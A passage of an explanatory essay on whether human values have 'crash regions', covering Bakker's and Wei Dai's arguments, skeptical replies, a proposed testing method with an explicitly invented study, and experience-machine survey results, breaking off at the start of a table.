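# Do human values have crash regions? The skeptical replies and how to test them

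## What crash regions are said to be

A crash region, or crash space, is a set of situations in which human values seem to apply but fail to guide people in a way they would accept after careful thought. The term comes from the Canadian novelist R. Scott Bakker, who published the short story *Crash Space* (2015) in the journal *Midwest Studies in Philosophy* with a postscript on the theory behind it. Bakker holds that moral feelings and concepts are tools that suit a limited range of circumstances, and that technology is taking people out of that range. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, reached a similar view by comparing human values with machine-learning systems. Skeptics reply that people make their values by deliberating and can always make more, that apparent breakdowns are only a feeling of strangeness that wears off, or that people have used moral practice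 to cope with radical novelty many times before.

The definition covers only cases where our values "seem to apply". In a crash region people go on feeling guilty, citing rights and appealing to fairness as they always have, but arrive at results that they would reject if they thought the matter through. Bakker writes that the tools "seem to fit the description, but cannot seem to get the job done". Questions about prime numbers are not a crash region for kindness, because nobody expects kindness to apply to them. An ordinary dilemma does not count as a crash either. Someone who must break a promise in order to sit with a sick friend may find the choice painful, but knows what is at stake on each side and can usually live with the answer afterwards.

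### Shortcuts, cues and broken links

Šum's *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips. An interview with R. Scott Bakker* notes that Bakker writes epic fantasy, thrillers and theoretical essays. His argument about crash space comes from the essays, and it starts with how people predict and judge one another in everyday life without knowing anything about brains. They use heuristics, shortcuts that get a usable answer from very little information. Someone who sees a friend's eyes fill with tears infers distress and offers comfort. The inference uses one visible cue and no information about the nervous system, and it works because tears and distress usually go together.

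Whether the judgment is reliable depends on a link between the cue and what it signals, which the person judging cannot see. Human ancestors did not need to know about this link, so that knowledge never evolved. If the link breaks, the cue still triggers the judgment. Bakker gives the example of psychosis, saying that anyone who has witnessed an episode knows how it feels when another person's words and expressions no longer connect reliably with what lies behind them.

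Changes to the surroundings break such links a few at a time. Bakker suggests that irrational fears and the "modern malaise" are signs that this has already happened in places. Changes to people themselves worry him more, because a person carries an altered mind into every situation. In *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism*, Bakker (2015) calls this the Augmentation Paradox: the more people improve one inherited capacity, the more they degrade every other capacity that relied on its old form. The extreme case is an "anarcho-ecology", an environment so variable that no shortcut works.

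On this account, knowledge can also do damage. Three Pound Brain (2018), Bakker's blog, treats the free will debate as a crash space. People hold one another responsible without seeing what causes their choices. When they hear a detailed causal explanation of a particular choice, they have two intuitions they cannot reconcile, one about a person deciding and one about a mechanism running its course. The psychologist Steven Pinker regards this conflict as a conceptual muddle, while Bakker thinks it arises because a mental shortcut built to work without deep information has been given that information.

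In September 2015 Bakker put the whole argument into five lines, in a comment that a group blog reposted as *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Shortcuts depend on a stable background that their users take for granted.
2. Social thinking consists of shortcuts.
3. So social thinking depends on a stable background.
4. Transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology, transforms that background.
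5. So transhumanism brings about the collapse of social thinking.

The last step claims more than the earlier ones support. A shortcut depends on the particular links it uses, and it can survive much change elsewhere. The telephone took faces out of conversation but left most social judgment working, because tone of voice still conveyed mood. The first four lines show only that some transformations will break some judgments, and how many has to be investigated. In the postscript to the story, Bakker is more careful about engineered surroundings and expects only local crash spaces that build up gradually. The postscript's claim about engineered people is nearly as sweeping as the five lines, though Bakker admits there that nobody can say in advance what form the disruption will take. The existence of crash regions requires only the modest conclusion that some judgments will break, while the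 "death of meaning", which Bakker also draws from the argument, requires the sweeping one.

### Turning down guilt

The story imagines people with almost complete control over their emotions, who can turn guilt down and bliss up whenever they like. Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who had solicited it for the journal, explained in 2016 why this power might ruin the people who have it. Guilt restrains behaviour only because it is partly outside a person's control. Someone who could switch it off would have little reason to avoid the acts that cause it.

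Schwitzgebel then described how one such change could lead to more. Suppose that a person, in one reckless moment, turns down all concern for tomorrow. That person now has less reason to turn the concern back up and less resistance to turning it down further. The same is true of moral feeling, since guilt and shame are part of what stops people from tampering with guilt and shame. Reckless moods pass in an ordinary brain, but with the technology a single ordinary lapse might start a series of changes that is hard to reverse.

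This mechanism differs from Bakker's broken cues. A person whose cues mislead may still notice the bad results and learn from them, but a person in the spiral has lost the concern that would have prompted the correction. Schwitzgebel said this could easily happen but did not claim that it must. One reader replied that runaway loops also run the other way, with strong emotion wearing down the restraint that might have checked it, as happens with zealots. If that is right, people are already prone to such spirals without the story's technology, which increases their speed and reach.

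Schwitzgebel also said that human values ought to work, roughly, in environments that share their basic structure with those of our evolutionary and cultural past. In this report, the familiar range means the kinds of situation in which people have formed and tried out their moral feelings, concepts and rules. Its extent depends greatly on whether culture counts. If only the conditions of early human evolution set the range, modern cities already lie outside it, yet people there do not seem to have lost all moral guidance. If culture counts, the range grows whenever a society learns to live with something new, so we can tell little from its present limits about where they will be in a century.

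### From human nature to AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want or value. Dai applied one of the field's standard worries about AI to people themselves. A classifier is a program that learns to sort things, such as photographs of cats and dogs, from labelled examples. It tends to fail on inputs unlike the ones it learned from, a problem engineers call distributional shift. It also fails on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to fool it. Dai saw no reason to expect the human sense of value, which evolution put together with little foresight, to do any better.

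The comparison led Dai to think it more likely that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations than that human values go wrong in a few rare cases, as software with bugs does. On this view, the region's borders are hard to describe, and there is a lot of bad behaviour all around it.

In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem sentient. Dai asks whether the player may shut it down, whether saving the game first helps, and whether saving still helps if the player never intends to resume. Dai also asks whether it matters if the same creatures are living in other copies of the game, either elsewhere or on the same machine. Dai added that never shutting the game down isn't a safe answer, because the computing power might have gone to something much more valuable. Many people will have a quick feeling about whether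 the player may shut the game down, but it is much less clear that they have one worth trusting about duplicates.

Researchers who answered Dai mostly agreed that some situations make people judge badly, but disputed how closely people resemble classifiers. One expected quick moral intuitions to be badly wrong outside present conditions, but was not convinced that the same was true of explicit reasoning, which has coped with environments very far from the ancestral one. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are very close to a classifier's training data and still fool it. This difference weakens Dai's view that people judge well only in a small range of situations more than it weakens the claim that crash regions exist.

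Another participant trusted gut feeling more than reasoning. Someone reasoning from a grand theory of society may conclude that a whole class of people has to die, and gut feeling can then make them object. Dai replied that gut feelings are learned from a very narrow set of cases, and later suggested that feeling and reasoning act as checks on each other. The checks fail when both err in the same direction, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other.

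All this bears on the popular idea that an AI should act on idealised values, meaning what a person would value after some improvement, such as more information, more time to think or fewer mistakes. Many writers on alignment favour this because people's present wishes contain mistakes. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as quoted in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*.

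A related standard is reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that one should lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, has to give up one of those beliefs to reach it.

Bakker's term entered this discussion through a reader's comment in reply to *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the difficulties of idealised values. The reader quoted the postscript to *Crash Space* and said they would trust an imagined alter ego who sees more and thinks better over their present self, as long as it stayed within human evolutionary bounds. Beyond those bounds, crash space was "the expected outcome". Carlsmith called Bakker's piece evocative and did not contest the point. The free will example strengthens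 the comment, because nearly every account of idealised values counts more information as an improvement, and for Bakker information is one of the things that make intuitions crash.

An AI built to act on idealised values would follow verdicts that no actual person has reached. If the improvements move the imagined judge into a crash region, those verdicts come from faulty judgement. The AI could then do exactly what its makers asked and still bring about a world they had good reason to refuse, and the people living in it would have no obvious way to tell whether the verdicts were mistaken or wiser than their own.

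Bakker has since written about AI systems directly, most recently in *The 'Sapir Line' and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse* (2026).

### Three replies

The construction reply holds that people make their values through deliberation, so there is no fixed stock of them to run out. When existing rules do not cover a case, people argue about it, compare it with cases they understand and settle on an extension, meaning a judgment, rule or concept that applies existing values to the new case. On this view, values fail somewhere only in the sense that nobody has worked out an extension there yet. A blogger who debated the story with Bakker held nearly the same view, arguing that where intuitions no longer fit, people should rebuild them along with the tools and institutions around them, and should treat crash space as an opportunity. The blogger's version is milder, since it concedes that the old rules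 are obsolete in crash space and that humanity might fail to adapt and die out. Carlsmith's view that people partly create their values by choosing is also close to the reply, but it does not guarantee that a good extension will always exist.

According to the unfamiliarity reply, people flounder in strange cases because the cases are strange, so their floundering is no evidence about their values and will stop once they get used to such cases. One reader of Schwitzgebel's account observed that even the story's technology is partly familiar, since people already damp down their feelings to sit still for the dentist's drill, and the characters do the same thing more effectively. But the same reader stopped well short of the full reply, because the wish to adjust oneself has no natural point of satisfaction and only the limits of the brain have capped it until now. *Philosophy Through Science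 Fiction Stories*, a collection Schwitzgebel co-edited, lays out a related position held by moderates about human enhancement. They think that refusing a two-hundred-year life or a better memory out of attachment to humans as they are is as absurd as refusing penicillin. This claim is also narrower than the reply needs, since moderates defend improvements that leave people fundamentally unchanged, and Bakker's fears are mostly about changes that would alter people fundamentally.

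Defenders of the absorption reply argue from history that moral practice has repeatedly absorbed radical novelty, and that there is no good reason to think the next novelty will defeat it. Responding to Schwitzgebel in 2016, Bakker singled out the philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose arguments seem to count directly against the crash space thesis. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, excerpted in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), Buchanan lists literacy, numeracy, the institutions of science, computers and the internet among the ways humans have already enhanced themselves, and says they are good at it. If the Augmentation Paradox held without exception, literacy should have wrecked whatever depended on unaided memory and speech, yet social life went on. But Buchanan does not go as far as the reply does. He warns that appeals to human nature are tricky on either side of the enhancement debate,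 and *The New Atlantis* describes him as much more wary of the ethical and social problems than many other advocates. His examples are also improvements in what people can do, which a society can gain without its moral rules keeping pace.

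## What would count as evidence for or against them

Literacy and the internet are evidence against crash regions only if the claim implies that such changes should have gone badly wrong. Bakker and Dai don't say whether it does, and they don't specify what counts as a failure, how common failures should be or how long people may take to recover. Values also fail inside the familiar range. People answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and whole countries support wars they later regret. A list of bad judgments about strange cases therefore proves little by itself.

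To be testable, the claim must compare strange cases with familiar ones. One testable version is that in a specified kind of unfamiliar situation, people's moral judgments fail clearly more often than in familiar cases of similar difficulty, and keep failing after people have got to know the situation and deliberated about it in ways they accept. If the difference disappears after that, the situation was not a crash region.

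One situation in which people's values fail is enough to show that crash regions exist. Dai's stronger view is that values usually fail outside the familiar range, and testing it takes a fair sample of unfamiliar situations. Philosophers choose thought experiments because they are hard, so a collection of famous ones would make almost anyone's values look broken. A fairer method is to have people list the new situations they expect over the next thirty years, before anyone knows how the public will react to them.

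### Four ways for values to fail

Sometimes people recognize a moral question, work at it, and find no answer they can hold on to. Dai's question about duplicate creatures in a computer game may be like this. A comment in *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* raises the possibility that some people's moral judgments would never settle, and would wander among several resting points however long they thought. Researchers can mistake indifference for this failure, since someone who sees nothing at stake has no answer either. They can also hide the failure by forcing an answer. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of people bringing their rules into line with their intuitions about cases. When a simulated person postpones a hard case and meets it again, the program deletes the intuition that made it hard.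 Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed it this way so that everyone in the model would reach an equilibrium. A survey without a "cannot say" option does much the same to real people, perhaps without anyone noticing.

People reach conflicting verdicts when they accept two standards that used to give the same answer and no longer do. In an example from *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), two ways of judging happiness agree in most real situations but give opposite answers on whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. People had been treating the two standards as one and had never needed to decide which one they meant, whereas in the dilemma of the promise and the sick friend they always knew that two things were at stake.

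People's verdicts can also shift with features they themselves consider irrelevant, such as which of two descriptions they read first. Changing their minds after learning a new fact is not a failure. Path dependence is more serious, because the same information and arguments leave people with different values depending on the order in which they encounter them. It is common in ordinary life, since people pick up many of their values from whoever they happen to meet, so it suggests a crash only where there is more of it than usual.

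The last kind of failure is a confident verdict that people later recognise as disastrous. In the postscript to *Crash Space*, Bakker suggests that something as harmless-looking as a general ability to wipe painful memories might destroy us. Suppose a society approves of it almost unanimously and finds decades later that people have stopped learning from the harm they do. A survey at the time would have shown agreement and confidence. But regret alone does not prove that values failed. If the treatment turned out to cause liver damage that nobody could have foreseen, the forecast was wrong and the values may have been fine.

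Confident disaster is much stronger evidence against the construction reply than having no verdict is. The reply's defenders expect people to have no verdict on a new question at first, but people who believe they already have a good extension see no reason to look for another.

### What to settle before testing

Researchers have to decide whose values they are testing. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, shows how much this choice matters with a computer model of reflective equilibrium. Given a set of starting commitments, the program searches for a theory that fits them and explains a lot with few principles. It then revises the commitments to fit the theory, while keeping them close to the original set, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. In one example, the starting commitments say that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five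 hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The program ends with the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one, and drops the commitment that allowed diverting the trolley.

In Freivogel's main set of simulations, 13,621 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77 percent) led to only one. Freivogel then compared 2,444 pairs of different starting points, where each starting point had a single equilibrium, and found that only 648 pairs (27 percent) reached the same equilibrium. Nothing in the model is strange or new to anyone, so people with different starting points can be expected to disagree a good deal even without a crash. Deliberation still raised the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7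 to 31 percent. A test of one person's values should therefore compare the routes that person might take, while a test of shared values has to allow for initial disagreement.

Which ways of deliberating are permitted also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that an initial question is which judgments may enter the process. A permissive view admits any opinion, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter count only intuitions that are stable over time and formed without distraction. Their rule makes sense for ordinary ethics, but in a test for crash regions it would exclude some of the evidence, because unstable reactions are one of the signs to look for.

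People can also reasonably handle a clash between a principle and an intuition in different ways. Baumgaertner and Lassiter list four: ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how far a case may depart from the principle and still fall under it. In their simulations, ten people who started with different rules and had little in common ended up in nearly ten different equilibria. Even people who started with the same rule tended to drift apart, especially when they had more intuitions. They reached similar equilibria only when they also had the same habits of deliberation, ranked the features of cases alike, and took the cases in the same order, among other things.

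The format of a discussion can greatly affect how much agreement researchers find. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), language models debated while playing people with conflicting interests. They reached full consensus 6 percent of the time when they had a closed list of possible actions and three rounds of debate. Under another design, which added a step for integrating their positions, the researchers counted all 60 debates as converged. Anyone who chose the format after seeing the results could report almost any level of agreement.

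A test also needs a time limit, although any limit seems arbitrary in theory. Carlsmith observes that however long an imagined thinker has had, one can always ask what a few more copies of the thinker would have concluded in another thousand years. In practice, the limit is when the decision must be made. If a technology spreads within ten years and a good rule for it takes eighty, the rule comes too late for most of the people who needed it. The construction reply could be true over eighty years without being reassuring over ten, so a test should report where opinion stood at the deadline and whether it was still changing.

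The hardest question is how to identify a failure without assuming a moral truth to check against. The natural standard is people's own judgment after careful thought, but their approval after a change is weak evidence that the change was good. Carlsmith points out that brainwashing someone into caring only about paperclips could also make them approve of the brainwashing. The characters in Schwitzgebel's spiral would likewise feel no guilt about having reduced their guilt. Asking only people who have never lived with a change has the opposite problem, since they may reject it just because it is unfamiliar.

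A workable test is to ask both people who have lived with the change and equally well-informed people who have not. Values have failed if both groups reject the result and have worked if both accept it. If the groups disagree, the case stays undecided. People can also write down beforehand which outcomes they would call a disaster, which helps when a change affects everyone and leaves no outsiders to ask. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a further check. He holds that there is no real equilibrium if official theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". A verdict would fail this check if people defended it in a seminar but could not live by it.

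### Versions that nothing could refute

No number of successes can refute the claim that a crash region exists somewhere, because the crash may lie in a situation nobody has tried. Nor can repeated failures refute the claim that people will eventually find a good extension, because they may still find one later. Either claim becomes testable once its defenders name a kind of situation and a date.

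A broad definition can also protect a claim from counterevidence. In the comments under an online copy of Bakker's story, Bakker predicted that most people would abandon stories that help them cope for stories that help them escape, and saw geek culture as an early symptom. The blogger debating the story with Bakker replied that escape is also a form of coping, if possibly a bad one, since humans are "coping-beings through and through". Bakker objected that everything would then count as coping, even suicide. The blogger agreed that a retreat into fantasy "simply won't do".

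That concession made the blogger's position testable, because a prediction that people will cope can't be wrong if no behaviour would count as not coping. "Extension" can be defined too loosely in the same way. A society might answer a new moral question by persecuting whoever raises it, and a defender of the construction reply could call the resulting rule an extension. The reply stays testable only if an extension must be something people accept after careful thought.

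In the same exchange, Bakker came close to the opposite position, in which every adaptation is part of the crash. Bakker wrote that creativity is likely the enemy, because each aid people devise to cope with unreliable social intuitions will probably make those intuitions even less reliable. An adaptation that fails then confirms the theory, but one that works seems to confirm it too, since its success only leads to trouble later. To avoid this, Bakker would have to say how long an adaptation must work before it counts as a success.

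In *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth*, Bakker predicts that social thinking will collapse. The prediction would be false if people with heavily altered minds could still tell, better than chance, what others felt. Nobody can run that test yet, and the degree of alteration would have to be agreed in advance, because otherwise Bakker could always reply that the change had not gone far enough.

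Defenders of the other two replies can also explain away or overlook counterevidence. A defender of the unfamiliarity reply can say that people are not used to the situation yet, however long their confusion lasts. A defender of the absorption reply can look only at societies that survived, which are the ones most likely to have left a record of how well they coped.

### Measuring agreement

Three of the four failures should show up as disagreement between one route of deliberation and another. A simple measure is the chance that two routes, picked at random, reach the same verdict. To calculate it, square the share of routes that reach each verdict and add up the squares:

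agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If 90 percent of routes lead to one verdict and 10 percent to another, the chance that two routes chosen at random lead to the same verdict is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With a 60/40 split, the chance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, close to the minimum of 0.50 for two verdicts. The minimum for three verdicts is 0.33, so researchers should offer the same number of options in every case they compare.

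People who reach no verdict need separate treatment. If nine in ten say they cannot tell and the rest agree on an answer, counting "cannot tell" as a verdict gives an agreement score of 0.82, which looks like a success. Counting only matches between real verdicts gives 0.01. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) shows how much such choices matter in real data. Shao examined 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. When Shao held silent members to their last recorded answer, 24 percent of the groups had reached full consensus. The figure was 57 percent when Shao counted only people who had posted.

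### An invented study

Nobody has carried out the following study, and all its numbers are made up. In it, 1,200 adults answer three questions. The first is whether a child who gave up a job to nurse their mother should inherit more than their two siblings if the mother dies without a will. The second is whether abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy.

The third question is about a divided heir. It draws on Schwitzgebel's observation that ideas such as individual rights and "one person, one vote" assume that people stay separate. Again a mother of three has died without a will, but one of her children has since divided into two people, who both remember the same childhood and may merge again one day. Participants say whether the estate should be split into three shares or four.

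Participants first answer the questions privately. They then spend six weeks playing an online game whose characters own property, raise families, divide and merge, and answer again. After two weekends discussing all three questions in small groups, they answer for the last time. The table gives the split between the two answers and the agreement score, with three possible results for the divided heir.

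| Question | At the start | After acquaintance | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring child | 70/30: 0.58 | 70/30: 0.58 | 90/10: 0.82 |
| Abortion | 60/40: 0.52 | 60/40: 0.52 | 60/40: 0.52 |
| Divided heir, result A | 60/40: 0.52 | 90/10: 0.82 | 90/10: 0.82 |
| Divided heir, result B | 60/40: 0.52 | 60/40: 0.52 | 90/10: 0.82 |
| Divided heir, result C | 60/40: 0.52 | 60/40: 0.52 | 60/40: 0.52 |

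Result A favours the unfamiliarity reply, because agreement rises once people have lived with divided characters for a while. Result B favours the construction reply, because deliberation raises agreement but acquaintance alone doesn't. Result C looks like a crash, especially compared with the case of the caring child, where the same deliberation led most people to agree.

But abortion also produces result C. People have argued about it for generations and know what a pregnancy is, and many still disagree. If a score of 0.52 after long deliberation were enough to prove a crash, abortion would be a crash region even though it is a familiar question, and the term would mean little more than "controversial". A study therefore needs a baseline of familiar questions, including some on which people have never agreed.

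To tell result C from an ordinary controversy, researchers have to look at more than the overall score. Suppose all the groups discussing the divided heir hear the same two arguments, but half first hear that a parent owes each child the same, and the other half first hear that every living person counts equally. The final split is 90/10 in favour of three shares in the first half and 30/70 in the second. The combined split is 60/40, which gives a score of 0.52, as before. Yet two people who heard the arguments in the same order have a 0.70 chance of agreeing (the average of 0.82 and 0.58), while two who heard them in different orders have only a 0.34 chance (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7).

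Suppose that people split 60/40 on abortion whichever argument comes first. Both chances are then 0.52. People disagree with one another, but each of them would have held much the same view after a different discussion. With the divided heir, many participants would have reached a different view if the arguments had come in another order, which they would probably call irrelevant. That sensitivity to order is much better evidence of a crash than the low score.

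The invented study also needs two control groups, people who think alone and people who only answer the questions again, because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to acquaintance or discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had language models play Korean citizens and debate policy questions. Between 35 and 50 percent of the simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds, but in five of the six models the final balance of opinion was nearly the same when the same citizens deliberated alone, seeing only what they themselves had written. In the main model, just asking the question again changed 16 percent of the answers.

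The opening survey may itself distort what follows. When Jang and colleagues gave the simulated citizens a one-line reminder of their starting positions, far fewer of them changed sides. A commenter under Bakker's text described researchers planning an economic game who similarly worried that asking players halfway through what they expected from their partner might change how they judged the partner afterwards. The commenter's solution was to ask only half of the players. The invented study could likewise leave some participants unquestioned until the end.

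Language models are poor substitutes for human participants. Citizens simulated by language models gave answers that differed from those of real Koreans in national surveys by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Jang and colleagues built other simulated citizens from the records of participants in a 2017 deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. These matched neither the participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

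### Why agreement is not success

Even a perfect agreement score would not rule out that everyone is confidently and disastrously wrong. The logic puzzle shows this because it has a correct answer. Of the 100 human groups that Shao examined, 11 agreed on the right cards and 13 on the wrong ones, so groups that reached full consensus were wrong slightly more often than right. Language models agreed far more often. When Shao replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with ordinary words, 98.7 percent of the groups of models in a step-by-step reasoning mode reached full consensus, and 74 percent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

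People may also agree because they had the same experiences. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that deliberators may converge because they made similar choices along the way, not because of anything about the subject. If every school taught the arguments about divided heirs in the same order, pupils might agree almost completely, but their agreement would be evidence of how the schools taught.

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers have to look at what happens after a choice is made. In the invented study, the players could live for a year under the inheritance rule they had chosen. Researchers would then ask the players and well-informed outsiders whether they still accepted the rule, and compare the results with what the participants had defined beforehand as a disaster. If both groups rejected the rule after a high score, that would be strong evidence for a crash. If both continued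 to accept it, that would count against one, even if a minority had never liked the rule.

Past experiments on acquaintance and on deliberation have covered parts of this design, and the absorption reply depends mostly on historical cases. The table lists what we should expect under each position.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash claim, modest version: some crash regions exist | In at least one kind of situation named in advance, failures stay well above the familiar baseline after acquaintance and deliberation | Failures fall to the baseline, by the agreed date, in every kind of situation that its defenders named |
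| Crash claim, sweeping version: values fail in most situations outside the familiar range | The same happens in most of a fair sample of new situations | Most of the sample reaches the baseline, even if a few cases never do |
| Construction reply | Deliberation makes verdicts more stable, including where acquaintance alone does not help, and people still accept the new rules years later | The order of arguments still decides the verdict after long deliberation, or people adopt rules that both they and informed outsiders later reject |
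| Unfamiliarity reply | Failures fade as people gain experience, before any organised deliberation | Failures persist or grow among people with long experience, or fade only because people have stopped caring about what was at stake |
| Absorption reply | In a list of past novelties drawn up without regard to how they ended, most led to rules that later generations accept, without a disaster on the way | Many novelties on the list led to lasting failure, or the successes depended on conditions that new cases lack |

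## Testing whether the trouble is only unfamiliarity

Strangeness alone can produce most of the signs of a crash region, even in people whose values work well. One cause is attachment to the status quo, which also appears in ordinary choices. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers in which one group had much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60 percent preferred their current service, and under 6 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58 percent preferred their current service, and again under 6 percent wanted what the other group had. Both groups knew electricity well, so status quo bias is part of the baseline for familiar choices. Finding it in a strange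 case is a sign of a crash only if it is clearly stronger there.

Poor imagination is another cause. Weijers (2013) argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that people form a quick feeling about a new case by unconsciously matching it to their most similar experiences, and that details of those experiences then affect the feeling. Someone judging a life inside a flawless simulator may match it to a computer that keeps freezing. People may also refuse to believe the description. If they are told that a machine never fails but still worry that it will, they are judging a different machine from the one described.

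Disgust is harder to classify. People often feel it when they first hear of a new bodily technology and later stop feeling it, which suggests they were reacting to the novelty. But in a 1997 essay on human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. If Kass is right, people who have lost their disgust may have lost some knowledge with it.

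### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord devised a test for status quo bias. Suppose somebody thinks that a safe, affordable treatment to raise everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, perhaps because cleverer people would invent worse weapons. The test has three steps:

1. Ask whether raising the quantity in question, here intelligence, would be bad overall.
2. If the answer is yes, ask whether lowering it would be bad too.
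3. If the answer is yes again, ask why the present level should be better than the levels just above and just below it.

Most people who reject the treatment would also reject one that made everyone less intelligent. They must therefore think that the present average is a peak, with worse outcomes on both sides. Average intelligence could be at many levels, and few of them can be peaks, so it would be quite a coincidence if humanity were already at one. People who cannot explain the coincidence have reason to suspect that they prefer the present level because it is the present one.

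People who prefer the status quo can sometimes justify it. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require changing clothes, vehicles and buildings. They can also argue that evolution has already optimized the trait, that the change is too risky, or that it would turn people into different people. Bostrom and Ord reject all these arguments in the case of intelligence. They point out, for instance, that evolution adapted human traits to surroundings that no longer exist. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce but makes them ill now that food is plentiful.

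Their second test, the double reversal test, is meant to deal with all such answers at once. In an example with invented numbers, a chemical gets into the water supply and will lower the average intelligence score from 100 to 95. Nobody can remove it, but a permanent gene therapy would add 5 points. Almost everyone would accept the therapy, which keeps the average at 100. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent that. Yet without the chemical, the therapy would have raised the average to the same 105. Someone who welcomes 105 after the poisoning but would reject the therapy had there been no poisoning needs to explain the difference, since the risks of higher intelligence and most of the difficulties of adjusting to it are the same in both cases.

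Both tests work best for small changes to a single quantity. Bostrom and Ord concede that the simple test is less conclusive for large changes, which are the ones Bakker fears most, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. They also imagine repeating the double test, with a series of poisonings and therapies that leaves people far more intelligent than today, and ask at which step anyone should have refused. Bakker could agree that no single step looks wrong and still distrust the result, because by the tenth step nine earlier treatments have altered the people who approve it. Schwitzgebel's spiral has the same structure.

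One can also try the simple test on the technology in Bakker's story. Most people would not want less control over their feelings than they have now, so one can ask why they should not want more. Schwitzgebel's spiral offers an answer, because it starts when people gain control over their guilt, not when they lose it. If this is right, increasing control differs from reducing it, and someone can reject the technology without being biased.

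### The experience machine

The main experimental evidence on whether people are only reacting to strangeness comes from one thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers took the refusal to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make someone's life better or worse for them. But if people refuse only because the offer is strange, their refusal is little evidence of what they value.

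In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers put Nozick's case to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine might break down, which the case was supposed to rule out. Weijers classed another 10 percent as exaggerating the description, including some who found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia objects to this classification because Nozick's own reasons for refusing include the machine's artificiality. With all these refusals excluded, about three quarters of the remaining students still chose reality.

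Attachment to the status quo could also explain those choices, because the students were already living in reality. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) reverses the starting point. Participants imagine learning that their whole life so far has taken place inside a machine, and decide whether to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that they were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. When De Brigard told them nothing about their real life, 54 percent chose to return to it. Only 13 percent did so when told they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50 percent when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

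The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 percent figure, without mentioning the prison. That makes the effect look much larger than it is, since people have good reasons to avoid prison that are unrelated to the status quo. The fairer comparison is between 84 percent in Nozick's case and 54 percent in the version with no description, a drop of 30 points. Even that comparison is rough, because the two groups came from different universities. Each of De Brigard's groups also had only 24 people, so chance alone could easily shift a result by 20 points in either direction.

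The philosopher Basil Smith raised a further problem in 2011. Anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses every friend and relative they have ever known, and may want to stay for that reason. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) tested this with American adults recruited online. Of 140 people offered a place in a machine, 42 percent thought they should accept. Among another 101, who were told that their family and friends had all already moved into separate machines where nobody could reach them, 68 percent did. A good part of what looks like love of reality is therefore love of particular people, a familiar value that people were applying correctly to this case.

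De Brigard's reversal also leaves status quo bias in place, because it makes the machine the status quo. In his 2013 experiments, Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine half far more. About 55 percent of some eighty students said that Boris should choose the machine, roughly 40 points more than chose it in Nozick's case. Weijers changed the case in stages to see what caused the rise. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a history in both places added another 12. On these figures, the status quo matters, but less than many summaries of the research suggest.

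Boris's machine life is also much more pleasant than his real one, and someone can value reality but still think he should give it up for enough happiness. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three (90 percent) chose the real life. Of the other eight, seven either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

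| Study | Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
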